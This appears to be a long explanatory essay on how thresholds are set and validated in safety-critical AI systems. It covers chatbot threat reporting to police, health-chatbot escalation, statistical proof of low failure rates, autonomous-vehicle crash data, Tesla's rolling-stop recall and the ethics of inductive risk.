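The threshold formula supports a low threshold for alerting the police. Suppose a killing is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful police visit, and an alert would prevent one killing in ten. A missed alert is then as bad as 100 wrongful visits, so the company should alert the police if there is more than about a 1% chance that the danger is real (1 ÷ 101). Few people would call a 1% risk "credible". Another reason for a low threshold is that the potential victim has no say in the decision and usually no warning.

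Alerts can reach the police in time. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report, describes a Florida man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. OpenAI reported this to the FBI. The woman had kept screenshots of his messages to her, so the police could compare them with what he had told ChatGPT. He pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other felonies. The case supports reporting threats to the police, but it gives little guidance on how low the threshold should be, because he had named a target and a deadline and so would probably have met the stricter standard too.

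One argument against a low threshold is that the police would visit many people by mistake. If each person reported had exactly a 1% chance of hurting someone, 99 of every 100 visits would be to people who weren't going to hurt anyone. Some would be writing a crime novel or venting after an argument. Police officers could also start to ignore the reports, as nurses do when alarms are often false.

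Reporting a user can do serious harm before anyone has established what happened. In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI reported conversations about killing his eight-year-old son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) also stressed the need to examine the whole conversation. The Florida police also received only one side. A company that reports a user should include the chatbot's replies, since they can show whether the user was planning a crime, answering the chatbot's questions or taking part in a story.

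Surveillance can also drive away the people it is meant to find. If fear of the police led 20 of the 100 dangerous users in the worked example to stop confiding in the chatbot, the software would detect 72 users instead of 90, and the chatbot would lose its chance to persuade those 20 to get help. Nobody knows how large this effect is, and the 1% calculation does not include it.

OpenAI was right to stop expecting a stated target, method and time, because people planning violence have no reason to tell a chatbot all three. Sending officers when the risk is 1% is much harder to defend. In most uncertain cases, it is better to have a person look more closely, as with the review band on the ward.

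OpenAI's published figures don't show whether its new threshold is too high or too low. The company made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, about one for every 4.5 million weekly users. Rijo notes that it gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing the number of referrals or how many were mistaken. Other companies publish less. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold.

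### Choosing who receives the alert

Not every alert has to go to the police. The less harm a false alert to a given recipient does, the lower the threshold can be:

| Recipient | What a false alert can do | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| The user, who sees a helpline number | Annoy them | Almost any sign of distress |
| Someone the user chose, or a teenager's parent | Reveal a secret or start a family conflict | Serious distress, with no threat to others |
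| A crisis service or doctor | Lead to unwanted treatment and lost trust | A probable suicide attempt |
| Police | Lead to a search, detention or injury | A credible threat to another person |

OpenAI makes a similar distinction. According to Gizmodo, ChatGPT steers users who want to hurt themselves towards help, while conversations about hurting others go to human reviewers, who can report them to the police. The difference is reasonable because a suicidal user can still accept help, while the target of a planned attack may not know about it.

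Consent is easiest to get in advance. OpenAI announced a feature in February that lets adults name someone to notify if they need support. For teenagers with linked accounts, the company may notify parents of acute distress, but it doesn't let them read the conversations. This limit protects privacy but doesn't help a teenager who is afraid of the parent who is notified. A company should let such a teenager choose another adult.

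Some responses don't alert anyone outside the company. ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These steps need less evidence than a report to police, but they don't protect a potential victim, as the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

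Reports could also go to a specialist body instead of directly to the police. American companies already have to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse, NCMEC, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. A clearinghouse for violent threats could check whether the police already know the person, or whether other companies have reported them, before anyone sends officers. It would also have to keep a lot of sensitive information about people who have done nothing wrong.

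Each company now sets its own threshold for reporting violent threats. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a single national threshold for when companies must alert the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are those who profit from them. A legal duty to report would make companies' decisions more consistent. But if it punished companies only for failing to report real threats, they would have good reason to report almost everyone.

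### Do health chatbots send emergencies to care?

A health chatbot usually can't call an ambulance, so it has to persuade the patient to seek help. OpenAI writes in its April statement that ChatGPT directs people in distress to emergency help in the most serious cases. The statement gives no figures for how often the chatbot does this when it should, or how often it alarms people who don't need help.

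Long conversations are a particular concern because a person's condition can worsen during them. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT can respond less safely as conversations get longer, according to Gizmodo. The company wrote in April that it had made the chatbot better at recognising subtle warning signs in long conversations, but its statement includes no test results.

Some medical systems can pass a patient directly to a person. The company Hippocratic AI runs one called Polaris, which talks to patients by phone. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, the company's own account, describe a main conversation model with more than 30 specialised models supervising it, some of which decide whether to escalate. They report these error rates for escalation to a human:

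| System | Error rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024 | 15.0% |
| Polaris's main model alone | 7.4% |
| Polaris with all its supervising models | 0.07% |

These error rates don't show how often Polaris passes calls to people. A hundredfold improvement from adding independent checks would be impressive, but the number of emergencies Polaris still misses depends on what the company counted. Suppose 1,000 of every 1 million calls are emergencies and every mistake is a missed emergency. Polaris misses 700 of the 1,000 if 0.07% is a share of all calls, but fewer than one if it is a share of emergencies.

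To show that Polaris escalates safely, Hippocratic AI would need to report missed emergencies and unnecessary escalations separately. Outside clinicians could judge a random sample of calls without knowing what the software had decided, and researchers could check how many of the patients it didn't escalate went to an emergency department or died in the following days. To be 95% confident that Polaris misses no more than 0.07% of emergencies, they would need to check about 4,300 real emergencies and find no misses. The company reports more than 115 million patient interactions, so it probably has enough emergencies for this test.

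## Testing the rates, watching them in use and changing them

A claim that a system rarely does harm needs more evidence than most people expect. Suppose a system causes harm with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, an engineer finds the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

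n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system has been used n times without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, given that ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p when p is small and ln 0.05 is about −3. If a hospital has used a pump 300 times without a fault, for example, it can be 95% confident only that the pump fails in fewer than one use in 100.

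The rule also works for hours. To show a rate below one death per 10 million hours, the company with 3,000 driverless taxis needs 30 million hours without a death. At 10 hours a day, that takes 2.7 years, and any death makes it longer:

| Deaths so far | Hours needed | Time for 3,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 2.7 years |
| 1 | 47 million | 4.3 years |
| 2 | 63 million | 5.7 years |

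A safe fleet can easily fail this test. A fleet twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of driving 30 million hours without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. The test conditions also have to resemble future use, so 30 million hours in Phoenix are weak evidence of safety in snow.

### Two old warnings

According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and it runs for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. For an even chance of a billion further hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

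Finding and fixing faults isn't enough to reach a very low failure rate, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time grew twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Draft guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands on average, so nobody could claim a lower rate. A plant that needed a lower rate had to add separate protection. Engineers can test a claim of one failure in 10,000 by running 30,000 realistic demands. If the software handles them all without failing, the rule of three gives about 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than claimed.

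In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so an autonomous fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public used them.

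### What fleet data can show now

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles fall just short of RAND's first figure, so even without a fatal crash they would not quite be enough to show a death rate below the national average. Injuries are common enough to allow a much clearer comparison, as Kalra and Paddock expected. Waymo had 3 serious crashes where 58 were expected, a difference far too large to put down to chance. But Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers, so the warning about proving safety before release still holds.

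Other data support Waymo's figures. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas and years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population. Injury claims were still 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars, which is a fairer comparison.

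The average also combines types of crash with different results. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports no single-vehicle crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 54 for human drivers. It reports 34 rear-end crashes, only 41% fewer than the 57 expected for human drivers. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car was rarely the one that hit the other.

Few other companies publish their mileage, and the crash reports they file with NHTSA are easy to misread. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if it has little damage. Reversing crashes appear to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes as they do among human drivers if every tow is counted as a sign of a serious crash, but none remain if only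 tows of the other vehicle are counted.

### What a software update does to the evidence

All these records cover many versions of the software. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that any update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience.

Suppose the company with 3,000 taxis updates its software every two weeks. The fleet drives 420,000 hours on each version, so even if nobody is killed, the company can conclude only that the version causes fewer than one death per 140,000 hours, which is 71 times the target rate. Most of the earlier evidence probably still applies, because most of the software hasn't changed, but the company has to justify relying on it. Updates can also introduce serious faults, as one did with Waymo's school-bus fault. If each update had a 1% chance of doing so, there would be a 23%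 chance of at least one serious fault in a year.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, suggest checking that an update causes no statistically significant decline. This check is too weak if the test is small. Suppose the ward software missed 40 of 200 deteriorations, and a new version misses 50 of another 200. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the new version could easily be worse.

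Running both versions on the same 200 patients is much more informative. If the new version misses 15 patients that the old one caught and catches only 5 that the old one missed, chance would produce a result this lopsided against the new version only about 2% of the time. The hospital should also decide in advance how large a decline it would accept and require evidence that the true decline is smaller.

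### Simulation, earlier knowledge and safety cases

Simulation can supply millions of hours of testing cheaply. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this but noted that doubt remains about the test equipment and about whatever decides if the software behaved correctly. The National Academies add that a model trained in simulation may perform worse on real roads. A simulator works well for checking that an update still handles known dangers, but it can't reveal a danger that its designers left out. Few designers would have thought to simulate another car throwing a pedestrian under a robotaxi.

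Engineers also know something about a system before they test it. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that certainty about reliability is rarely possible and that expert judgement will remain important. Conservative Bayesian methods use that judgement but assume the worst case for everything the expert hasn't claimed.

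Suppose an engineer is 90% confident, from design reviews and earlier tests, that the taxis cause at most one death per 100 million hours. The company has to show only that they cause at most one per 10 million. For the remaining 10%, the method assumes a rate just above the limit, because that is the unacceptable rate a clean record is least able to rule out. After t hours without a death:

odds that the fleet meets the target = starting odds × e^((10⁻⁷ − 10⁻⁸) × t)

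| Starting confidence in the stricter rate | Hours without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 75% | 21 million |
| 90% | 8 million |

Good earlier evidence shortens the wait from three years to nine months, but the company has to justify the 90%, and a development method's reputation isn't enough to justify it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knows only that a method succeeded in all ten of its previous projects should be about 92% confident that the next will succeed. But that assumes that the projects are alike and that somebody has confirmed all ten successes, which would itself take years for such low rates.

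A safety case uses this evidence to support claims, with arguments that connect the two. Suppose the taxi company has records of 75,000 encounters with a person in the car's path and found no misses. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a company measured from the useful claim it wants to make, which here is that perception will miss fewer than one person in 25,000 next year. To support that claim, the company has to show that next year's encounters will be similar, that the software won't change in a way that matters, and that its reviewers would have noticed a miss. If the car saved a record only when it detected someone, the records would contain no misses however bad the detector was.

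Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts defeaters. They want the company to write them down and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk, because the main hazards in assurance are complacency and confirmation bias. They also distinguish how safe the system is judged to be from how confident anyone can be in that judgement, so a claim such as "fewer than one miss in 25,000" is incomplete without a confidence level, such as 95%.

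### A worked limit of 5%

Lee and colleagues applied a safety case to a government office that compares bids from suppliers. Two people normally score each bid. In the trial, the AI model GPT-4o replaced one of them, and the researchers asked whether a person and GPT-4o would be at least as reliable as two people.

| | Result on 200 synthetic bids |
|---|---|
| Inconsistency between two people | 3.0% |
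| Inconsistency between a person and the AI | 2.8% |
| Highest acceptable rate | 5% |

Lee and colleagues report that the 2.8% is below the limit with 95% confidence and conclude that the office can safely adopt the system. The comparison with a human pair is sensible because nobody knows the correct score for a bid, but the statistical margin is thin. If reviewers simply agreed or disagreed on each bid, 2.8% would mean five or six disagreements, and the upper confidence limit would be between 5.2% and 5.8%, which fails the test. Four disagreements would have passed. Since 2.8% of 200 is 5.6, the real measure must have been an average or a graded score, which could give a narrower range. With about 350 bids and the same rate, even the simple count would pass.

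The 5% limit is also loose. An AI that disagreed with people in 4.5% of cases could pass a large enough test, even though people disagree with each other in 3%. In places, Lee and colleagues apply the 5% to the difference between these two rates instead, which would allow the AI to disagree with people in 8% of cases.

More importantly, the person and the AI can agree and both be wrong, as when they overlook the same false statement in a bid. A hospital that used this test on the ward could approve software that misses the same patients its nurses miss. It would learn more by comparing the nurses' and the software's judgments with what later happened to the patients.

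### What to watch in use

Some assumptions can be checked only after release. The National Academies give the example of software that detects unfamiliar objects, which engineers can test only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of. A hospital or company therefore needs to keep measuring, and each measure can improve for a bad reason:

| Measure | How the hospital gets it | How it can improve while patients become less safe |
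|---|---|---|
| Misses found later | Check every cardiac arrest and unplanned transfer to intensive care for an earlier alarm | Full beds mean fewer transfers, so fewer misses come to light |
| False alarms | Count alarms for patients who stayed stable without treatment | The threshold goes up and misses rise |
| Overrides | Record each cancellation and its reason | Nurses ignore alarms instead of cancelling them |
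| Escalations | Count cases in the review band | The software becomes overconfident about unfamiliar patients |
| Waiting times | Time each alarm until someone reaches the bedside | Unanswered alarms drop out of the average |
| Calibration | Compare predicted and actual risk near the threshold | Overestimates for one group cancel underestimates for another |
| Results by group | Repeat these measures by age, sex, ward and time of day | The hospital merges small groups into larger ones |

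The hospital should read these figures together, along with its tests of whether nurses catch inserted errors. Misses take the most work to find. In the earlier example, 40 of 8,860 assessments without an alarm were misses, so a random sample of 200 would contain about one. Checking the earlier assessments of patients who deteriorated is much faster.

A successful alarm can also look false. If a nurse responds to it and prompt treatment keeps the patient stable, the records show an alarm with no deterioration. Better care therefore makes the software appear to raise more false alarms. If the developer retrains it on those records, it may learn to classify such patients as safe and stop raising the alarm for them. The hospital should record what treatment followed each alarm and have a clinician judge a sample of cases.

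Deaths are too rare to give an early warning. At its target rate, the fleet of 3,000 taxis would have about 1.1 a year. If the company investigated whenever there were four or more deaths in a year, it would have a false alarm in about 3% of years, but if the death rate doubled, it would have only an 18% chance of noticing in any given year. It therefore needs to watch more common events that come before serious crashes, such as hard braking, driving into closed lanes and losing track of a pedestrian.

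Raw counts can mislead as a fleet grows. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), incidents per million autonomous miles fell while the overall incident count rose slightly. Both trends were small enough to be chance, and the mileage covered only California while the incidents came from other places too. Rates can mislead too. In this invented example, a company expands in the suburbs:

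| | Suburbs: miles | Suburbs: injuries per million miles | City centre: miles | City centre: injuries per million miles | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 million | 0.4 | 80 million | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Second year | 120 million | 0.5 | 80 million | 1.2 | 0.78 |

The overall rate falls by 11%, even though the cars have become at least 20% more dangerous in both places. Using Waymo's adjusted benchmark or publishing results for each city reduces this problem.

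Empty cars have a similar effect. Just over half of the driverless crashes in Jang's data involved an empty car. Among the crashes that Jang compared for severity, someone was hurt in 14% of those with an empty car and 44% of those with an occupied one. A company could therefore report fewer injuries per mile simply by driving more empty miles.

### Changing a setting

When the figures show that a setting is wrong, the hospital needs a way to change it without creating a new danger. The record for moving from setting A to the stricter setting B could look like this:

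| | |
|---|---|
| Owner | The medical director, who can also reverse the change |
| Reason | Nurses answer only 60% of alarms |
| Test | Run both settings on last year's patients and review every additional miss |
| Limited release | Two wards for eight weeks |
| Rollback | Return to setting A if nurses still answer fewer than 80% of alarms |

The owner should write the rollback condition before the release, because people who have worked on a change tend to find reasons to keep it. The 80% figure is the break-even response rate calculated earlier.

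A limited release finds only common problems. If the taxi company gives an update to 150 cars for a week, the cars drive 10,500 hours in total. If no problems occur in that time, the company can rule out only faults that cause trouble more than once in about 3,500 hours. Rarer faults will first appear in the full fleet, so the company must be able to restore the old version quickly.

In the United States, a medical device company can get some changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how the company will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the ward software might allow yearly retraining, provided that the new version misses no more deteriorations in any age group than the current one. Using the software on children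 would still need a new review. Such plans make routine improvements faster, but their value depends on how demanding the agreed tests are.

### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's "rolling stop" function shows that a carefully specified setting can still be a bad one. On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent an update with the function to drivers testing its Full Self-Driving Beta software. When switched on, it let a car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists the other conditions: good visibility, a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction, and no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists detected nearby.

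The software did what Tesla had designed it to do, so testing it against its specification would have found nothing wrong. The weakness was that one condition for a rolling stop, that the car had detected no pedestrians, was also met when the car failed to detect a pedestrian who was there. A complete stop gives the car more time to notice someone it has missed, and the rolling stop removed that protection when it was needed, which was when the software wrongly judged the road to be clear.

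Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable the rolling-stop function in all 53,822 affected cars. It said it knew of no crashes or injuries. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). The absence of known crashes is weak evidence of safety, because Tesla didn't say how many rolling stops the cars had made or how often cars that stop fully crash at the same junctions. Without those numbers, nobody can use the rule of three to estimate how dangerous the function might have been.

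The release had some of the right controls. Tesla had written down precise limits, started with a small group of drivers and could switch the function off remotely within weeks. But drivers had been using the function for 15 months by then, and the recall report gives no reason for introducing it and lists no safety test that it had to pass.

In February 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with the same driving software. Fortune (2023) reported that the faults included failing to stop completely. Disabling the function evidently hadn't made them stop every time, so Tesla needed to keep measuring how the cars behaved at junctions after the first recall.

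## Why these settings are ethical choices, and who should make them

Testing can show how often cars that roll through stop signs hit someone, but people have to judge how many collisions a few saved seconds are worth. Every threshold in a safety-critical system requires the same kind of judgment. Philosophers of science call the underlying problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

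### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the argument its best-known form. Evidence never proves a scientific claim completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. To use Rudner's examples, most people would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

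Statistical conventions hide the same judgement. Rudner cites a textbook that gives 1%, 5% and 0.3% as the usual significance levels and adds that there is "nothing sacred" about them. The 95% confidence in the driverless taxi company's test is also a convention, and other levels would have led to different waits:

| Confidence required | Hours without a death | Time for 3,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
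| 90% | 23 million | 2.1 years |
| 95% | 30 million | 2.7 years |
| 99% | 46 million | 4.2 years |

Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% would add a year and a half of testing, but it would cut the chance of approving a fleet that only just fails the target from 5% to 1%. Statistics can't settle whether the delay is justified, because that depends on how much harm a bad fleet would do and how many people human drivers would kill in the meantime.

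Heather Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had hoped to keep values out of the stage at which scientists justify their claims. In a 2000 paper, she argued that inductive risk arises even earlier, when scientists describe their evidence. Her main example was a set of liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin. Pathologists disagreed about which slides showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes a study more likely to overstate the danger, and not counting them makes it more likely to understate the danger.

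The developer of the ward software faces this choice before anyone sets a threshold. Some past patients went to intensive care only as a precaution. If the developer labels their cases as deteriorations, the software will give similar patients higher scores.

### Can the software just report a probability?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and should leave the decisions to others, because the seriousness of a mistake depends on how people use the hypothesis. Suppose tests make it very likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but too low to justify vaccinating children, and scientists can't tell from the hypothesis which use people have in mind.

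This is good advice for designing the ward software. If the model reports an 8% risk, the hospital can apply a different threshold to each action. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, the threshold for calling a nurse is 5%, so 8% is enough. Suppose the software could also start the drug that sometimes causes severe bleeding. If a wrong dose is as bad as 20 false alarms and failing to treat is as bad as a miss, the threshold for the drug is 20 ÷ (20 + 19), or 51%. When a product shows only "alarm" or "no alarm", the vendor has chosen a threshold that the hospital should choose.

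Jeffrey's reply moves the value judgement to whoever sets the threshold but doesn't remove it. A scientist can stop at reporting a probability, but a system that controls brakes has to act. In Jeffrey's own example, someone may be 80% sure that the ice on a lake will hold, but "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way". A car that may be about to hit a pedestrian has no time to report a probability and wait for a decision, so an engineer has to decide beforehand how likely a collision must be before the car brakes.

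Rudner had also anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that it is the right probability. A defender of Jeffrey could answer that being 80% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. That answer works for a person's opinion but less well for a product, because someone has to accept that a model's probabilities are accurate enough before a developer releases it. In the test of the ovarian tumour model, there were 23% more cancers than predicted, and whether such an error is tolerable depends on how surgeons use the predictions. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches a similar conclusion about scientists who advise governments.

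### The case for looking at ordinary driving

Much of the public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has been about the trolley problem, which is a different kind of choice from these settings. In that problem, which grew out of a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the driverless version, a car must either hit a group of pedestrians or swerve and kill someone else. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Moral Machine website asked visitors whom such a car should spare.

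The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that everyday situations deserve more attention, such as approaching a crosswalk with a poor view or turning left across traffic. They happen constantly, and every car in a fleet handles them the same way.

Suppose a parked van hides one end of a crosswalk and a pedestrian steps out 15 metres in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s².

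| Approach speed | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Stops about 4 metres short |
| 40 km/h | Hits the pedestrian at 19 km/h |
| 50 km/h | Hits the pedestrian at 38 km/h |

Driving the last 50 metres at 30 km/h instead of 40 takes 1.5 seconds longer. If someone steps out like this once in a million passes, the lower speed adds about 417 hours of travel time for each collision it prevents. A fleet of 3,000 taxis, each passing 100 such crosswalks a day, makes 110 million passes a year, so the lower speed prevents about 110 collisions a year. Whoever sets the speed decides how much delay is acceptable to avoid injuring a pedestrian, even though no individual drive involves a dilemma.

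Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine two programmers arguing over how much of a self-driving car's training data should show crashes in which somebody is bound to get hurt. One wants the car to do the right thing in those crashes. The other replies that such crashes are very rare and that training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving.

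Suppose the extra training for unavoidable crashes would save two lives a year in those crashes but cause five more deaths in ordinary traffic. A programmer who wants to save as many lives as possible should then leave it out, even if the car sometimes hits five people when it could have hit one. Basl and Behrends assume this trade-off without measuring it, and a large enough model might learn both tasks well. But their main point doesn't depend on the trade-off. Designers choose how a car behaves across all its driving, so they can't copy the answer to one imagined crash into the software and ignore how it affects the rest of that driving.

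Roff (2018) adds in *The folly of trolleys* that a car makes a long sequence of decisions, each based on uncertain estimates of its surroundings and what will happen next. Engineers reward a learning system for some results and penalize it for others, and they must decide what it does when two aims conflict, such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. Roff argues that the ethical questions lie in those choices. Teaching a car to solve trolley problems would take hundreds or thousands of examples labelled with the right answer, and philosophers don't agree on the right answers.

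### What the dilemmas are good for

The rarity of such crashes isn't a strong objection to the trolley problem, because philosophers use artificial cases to test one principle at a time. Patrick Lin, quoted by Roff, says these cases reveal whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. He also points out that programmers, unlike drivers, have time to get the answer right. Geoff Keeling has defended the cases on similar grounds. The cases needn't assume certain outcomes either, since Basl and Behrends note that a philosopher can easily describe a switch that works only 80% of the time.

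The best argument for taking the dilemmas seriously, from Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues, is that ordinary driving contains a statistical version of them. When a car passes between a cyclist and a truck, its position in the lane shifts risk from one to the other. *All things equal* (Milford, Malgir and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Google patent that describes how a car might choose its lane position to reduce its own risk.

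Suppose a fleet's cars drive between cyclists and trucks, keeping close to the cyclists, and six cyclists and one passenger die each year as a result. If the cars move 20 centimetres towards the trucks, three cyclists and two passengers die instead. Total deaths fall from seven to five, but one more passenger dies, and passengers are the company's customers. Whether to move the cars depends on whether only the total matters and whether people who chose the ride should bear more of the risk.

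Dilemmas can therefore help a company choose its principles, but the company will apply those principles mostly in ordinary traffic. A company that had settled every trolley problem would still have to choose its vehicles' lane positions, approach speeds and braking thresholds.

### A rule based on duty, and what experts think

Some engineers would rather avoid comparing lives. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Chris Gerdes, a mechanical engineer, describes a rule developed with Ford under which the car obeys traffic law unless it has to break it to avoid a collision. For example, it may cross a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist if there is no oncoming traffic. If someone else breaks the rules and causes the danger, the car does everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person without endangering a third person.

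This is a good default because other road users can predict what the car will do, and engineers can turn the rule into requirements such as a safe following distance. The car also doesn't have to forecast who would be injured in each possible crash, which Gerdes considers practically impossible. But if the brakes fail in front of two people crossing legally, the rule doesn't determine which of them to steer away from. Gerdes concedes that a car will do something in such situations, whether or not anyone designed its response.

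The rule also needs thresholds. A car can never detect with certainty that the oncoming lane is empty, so an engineer has to decide whether 99% confidence is enough or 99.99% is required. Rudner's argument applies to this decision just as it does to a rule that counts lives.

Milford and colleagues asked 46 people who design, program or regulate automated systems about two dilemmas. Most of these experts were directly involved in developing driverless cars. In one dilemma, a car has to hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, it can hit a fallen boulder and kill its occupant, or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then changed details, such as the number of people or their ages, to see what would change each expert's mind.

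| Reason for keeping or changing an answer | Experts |
|---|---|
| The number of lives | 17 |
| The rules of the road | 10 |
| Who was responsible or had accepted the risk | 10 |
| The character of the people involved | 5 |
| Protecting the occupant | 3 |

Thirteen experts kept both answers, eight changed both, 11 wavered, and six avoided the question. One of those six wanted the car to distribute risk according to several principles, which is close to Bonnefon's version of the problem.

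The counts are only a rough guide to how widely experts hold each view, because the interviewers asked each person different follow-up questions. Nearly all the experts also worked in Western countries. But the experts interviewed did not share a single principle. If a company leaves the choice to whoever writes the code, the settings will reflect that person's opinion and will probably change when someone else takes over.

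### Objections to focusing on the settings

The decision to deploy a system often matters more than any of its settings. Roff points out that driverless deliveries may mostly help affluent districts and do little for poor areas without a supermarket. No braking threshold will change that. But whether to deploy can also depend on the settings. In the earlier comparison, a hospital that considered a miss as bad as four false alarms would do better with the software at setting B than without it, but worse with the software at setting A than without it.

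Developers can measure how a learned system trades one error for another even if, as some object, the system contains no threshold. A car that steers directly from camera images, for example, has no line of code that makes it brake at 5%. But suppose its developer tests two versions on the same simulated trips, and the newer one hits 10 fewer pedestrians but brakes needlessly 400 more times. Keeping the older version makes sense only if hitting one pedestrian is less bad than 40 needless stops.

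Roff argues that developers have at best indirect responsibility for what a learning system does far away from them. That is reasonable for a bizarre manoeuvre nobody could have foreseen, but much less convincing for an error rate the company measured before release. The measurements may also show that the car is inconsistent, making, for example, 40 needless stops for each collision avoided by day but only five at night. No single ratio describes such a car, but the company now knows that it may be taking more risks with pedestrians after dark.

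The cost ratio implied by a threshold may not be one that anyone intended. A hospital may have set its threshold at 20%, which implies a ratio of four, only because its nurses couldn't answer any more alarms, so it would be unfair to conclude that the managers don't care about missed patients. Once someone has worked out the ratio, though, keeping the threshold is a decision, and the managers have to defend either the ratio or the number of nurses. Rudner warned against making such judgements "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

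### Who answers for the errors

When a system fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

After the Uber crash in Tempe, a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some responsibility because she had been looking away from the road. But she hadn't designed the braking delay, and Uber had relied on her to make up for it.

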